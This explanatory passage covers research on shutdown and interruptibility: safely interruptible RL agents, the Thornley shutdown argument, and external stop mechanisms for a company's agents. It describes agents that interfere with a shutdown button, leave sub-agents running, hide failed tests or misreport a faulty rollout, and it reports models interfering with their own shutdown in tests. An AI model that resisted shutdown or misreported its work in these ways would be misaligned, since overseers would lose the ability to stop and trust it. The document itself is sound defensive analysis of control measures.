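Orseau and Armstrong studied this question for reinforcement learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may then learn to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry. In other cases, a program might learn to disable the stop button.

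They call a program safely interruptible if, in the long run, the interruptions do not affect what it learns. It ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step, they update the estimate using the reward plus a discounted value for the next action:

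- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the program *actually took*.

Suppose someone interrupts the program and forces it to take a poor action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimates, so its estimates are lower for states where interruptions occur. Q-learning still bases its estimates on the best action, so the interruption has no lasting effect on them.

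Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. The program can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. It can also take a route that pays 1 at every step and is worth 2, but on the second step a person may force it to take an action that pays nothing. If this happens half the time, the route is worth at most

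1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75,

where the final 0.5 is the value of all later steps without further interruptions. Sarsa therefore learns to choose 0.9 and never goes where a person could interrupt it. Q-learning continues to value the route at 2.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When someone interrupts the program, the update uses an action the program would have chosen itself instead of the one it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised program that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this program, but the proof shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself make a program resist interruption.

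The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and a program that keeps trying every action. The stop button must therefore sometimes fail early in training, and may become fully reliable only as training continues indefinitely. Such a button may be acceptable in a simulation but not as an emergency stop on live servers. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models.

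A refusal is slightly different from an interruption, because it changes a single action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common learning methods do when the action carried out differs from the one the program chose. Some methods produce agents that ignore the change completely, while others produce agents that try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward. Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can choose a method that prevents agents from learning to get around constraints.

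The maintenance company can't make that choice, because its supplier trains the model. It can ask whether the supplier trains models with supervisors that refuse calls, and whether a refused call lowers the reward. It can also keep its own records of refusals out of any data it shares for training. An agent may still adapt to refusals within a single job, since they are part of the text it reads.

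### Why an agent might resist a stop

An agent that has never experienced an interruption could also have a reason to avoid one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's argument about how hard it is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

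In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make someone less or more likely to press it. Suppose the agent values finishing a database migration at 10 and being shut down halfway at 4. The table shows the average value of each choice.

| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Make pressing less likely | 10% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
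| Make pressing more likely | 90% | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent interferes with the shutdown button because it can't finish the migration after a shutdown, even though it places no value on its own survival. If it preferred shutdown to finishing, it would try to get someone to press the button. It will do neither only if it has no preference between the two outcomes, and an agent that pursues its goals competently will often prefer one of them.

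Thornley proves this under six assumptions. Most are standard conditions of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Another assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interferes with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this last assumption. An agent that strongly disliked interfering might leave the button alone even if that left the migration unfinished.

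Thorstad also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences, using the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Such an agent would obey the request, but it might still try to prevent anyone from making it, perhaps by not mentioning a fault. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions eliminated this in three leading models.

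Thorstad mainly challenges the claim that AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe because people could not shut them down. He finds that the arguments for this need further assumptions and evidence, and that some proposed solutions greatly reduce a model's performance. The maintenance company faces a smaller problem, and it doesn't need to settle whether agents will generally resist shutdown, because a single agent that resisted during a faulty rollout could do serious damage. It is unclear whether current language models have preferences as consistent as the theorem requires. Thornley's argument gives the company a reason not to rely on an agent's cooperation, but it doesn't show how often that cooperation would fail.

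### Stops that work without the agent's cooperation

*Human Control* (2023) separates three things that people often treat as one: a person's instruction to shut down, the agent's decision to obey it, and the shutdown of the agent and any sub-agents. The agent's earlier actions may influence whether the person gives the instruction. An agent can sincerely obey and still leave a sub-agent running.

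Asking the agent to stop, letting it carry out its own finishing steps and relying on it to pass the order to its sub-agents all require its cooperation. Other methods skip its decision, but each relies on something else:

| External stop | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The supervisor refuses every new call | No route around the harness |
| The company revokes the keys | Services that check the key at every call, and no other working key |
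| The controller stops renewing leases | Services that check the lease and whose clocks are nearly right |
| The operating system ends the process | A process on a machine that the company controls |
| The company cuts the links to the network and the model | No other connection, and no copy of the model on the same machine |

These methods fail in different ways, so using several is safer than depending on one. If an agent has obtained a second key, for example, the company can still end its process. But an agent with administrator access to the company's machines might defeat all five, so the accounts that operate these controls must be separate from those the agents use.

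None of the five prevents an agent from influencing the person who decides whether to stop it. An agent that hides failed tests or describes a faulty rollout as a success may never receive a stop order. The person should therefore check the payment service's record of charges, which the agent can't edit. For the most serious faults, a rule can trigger the stop directly from that record. For instance, if the payment service reports more than ten double charges in a minute, the stop controller could halt the rollout without waiting for anyone to read the agent's account.
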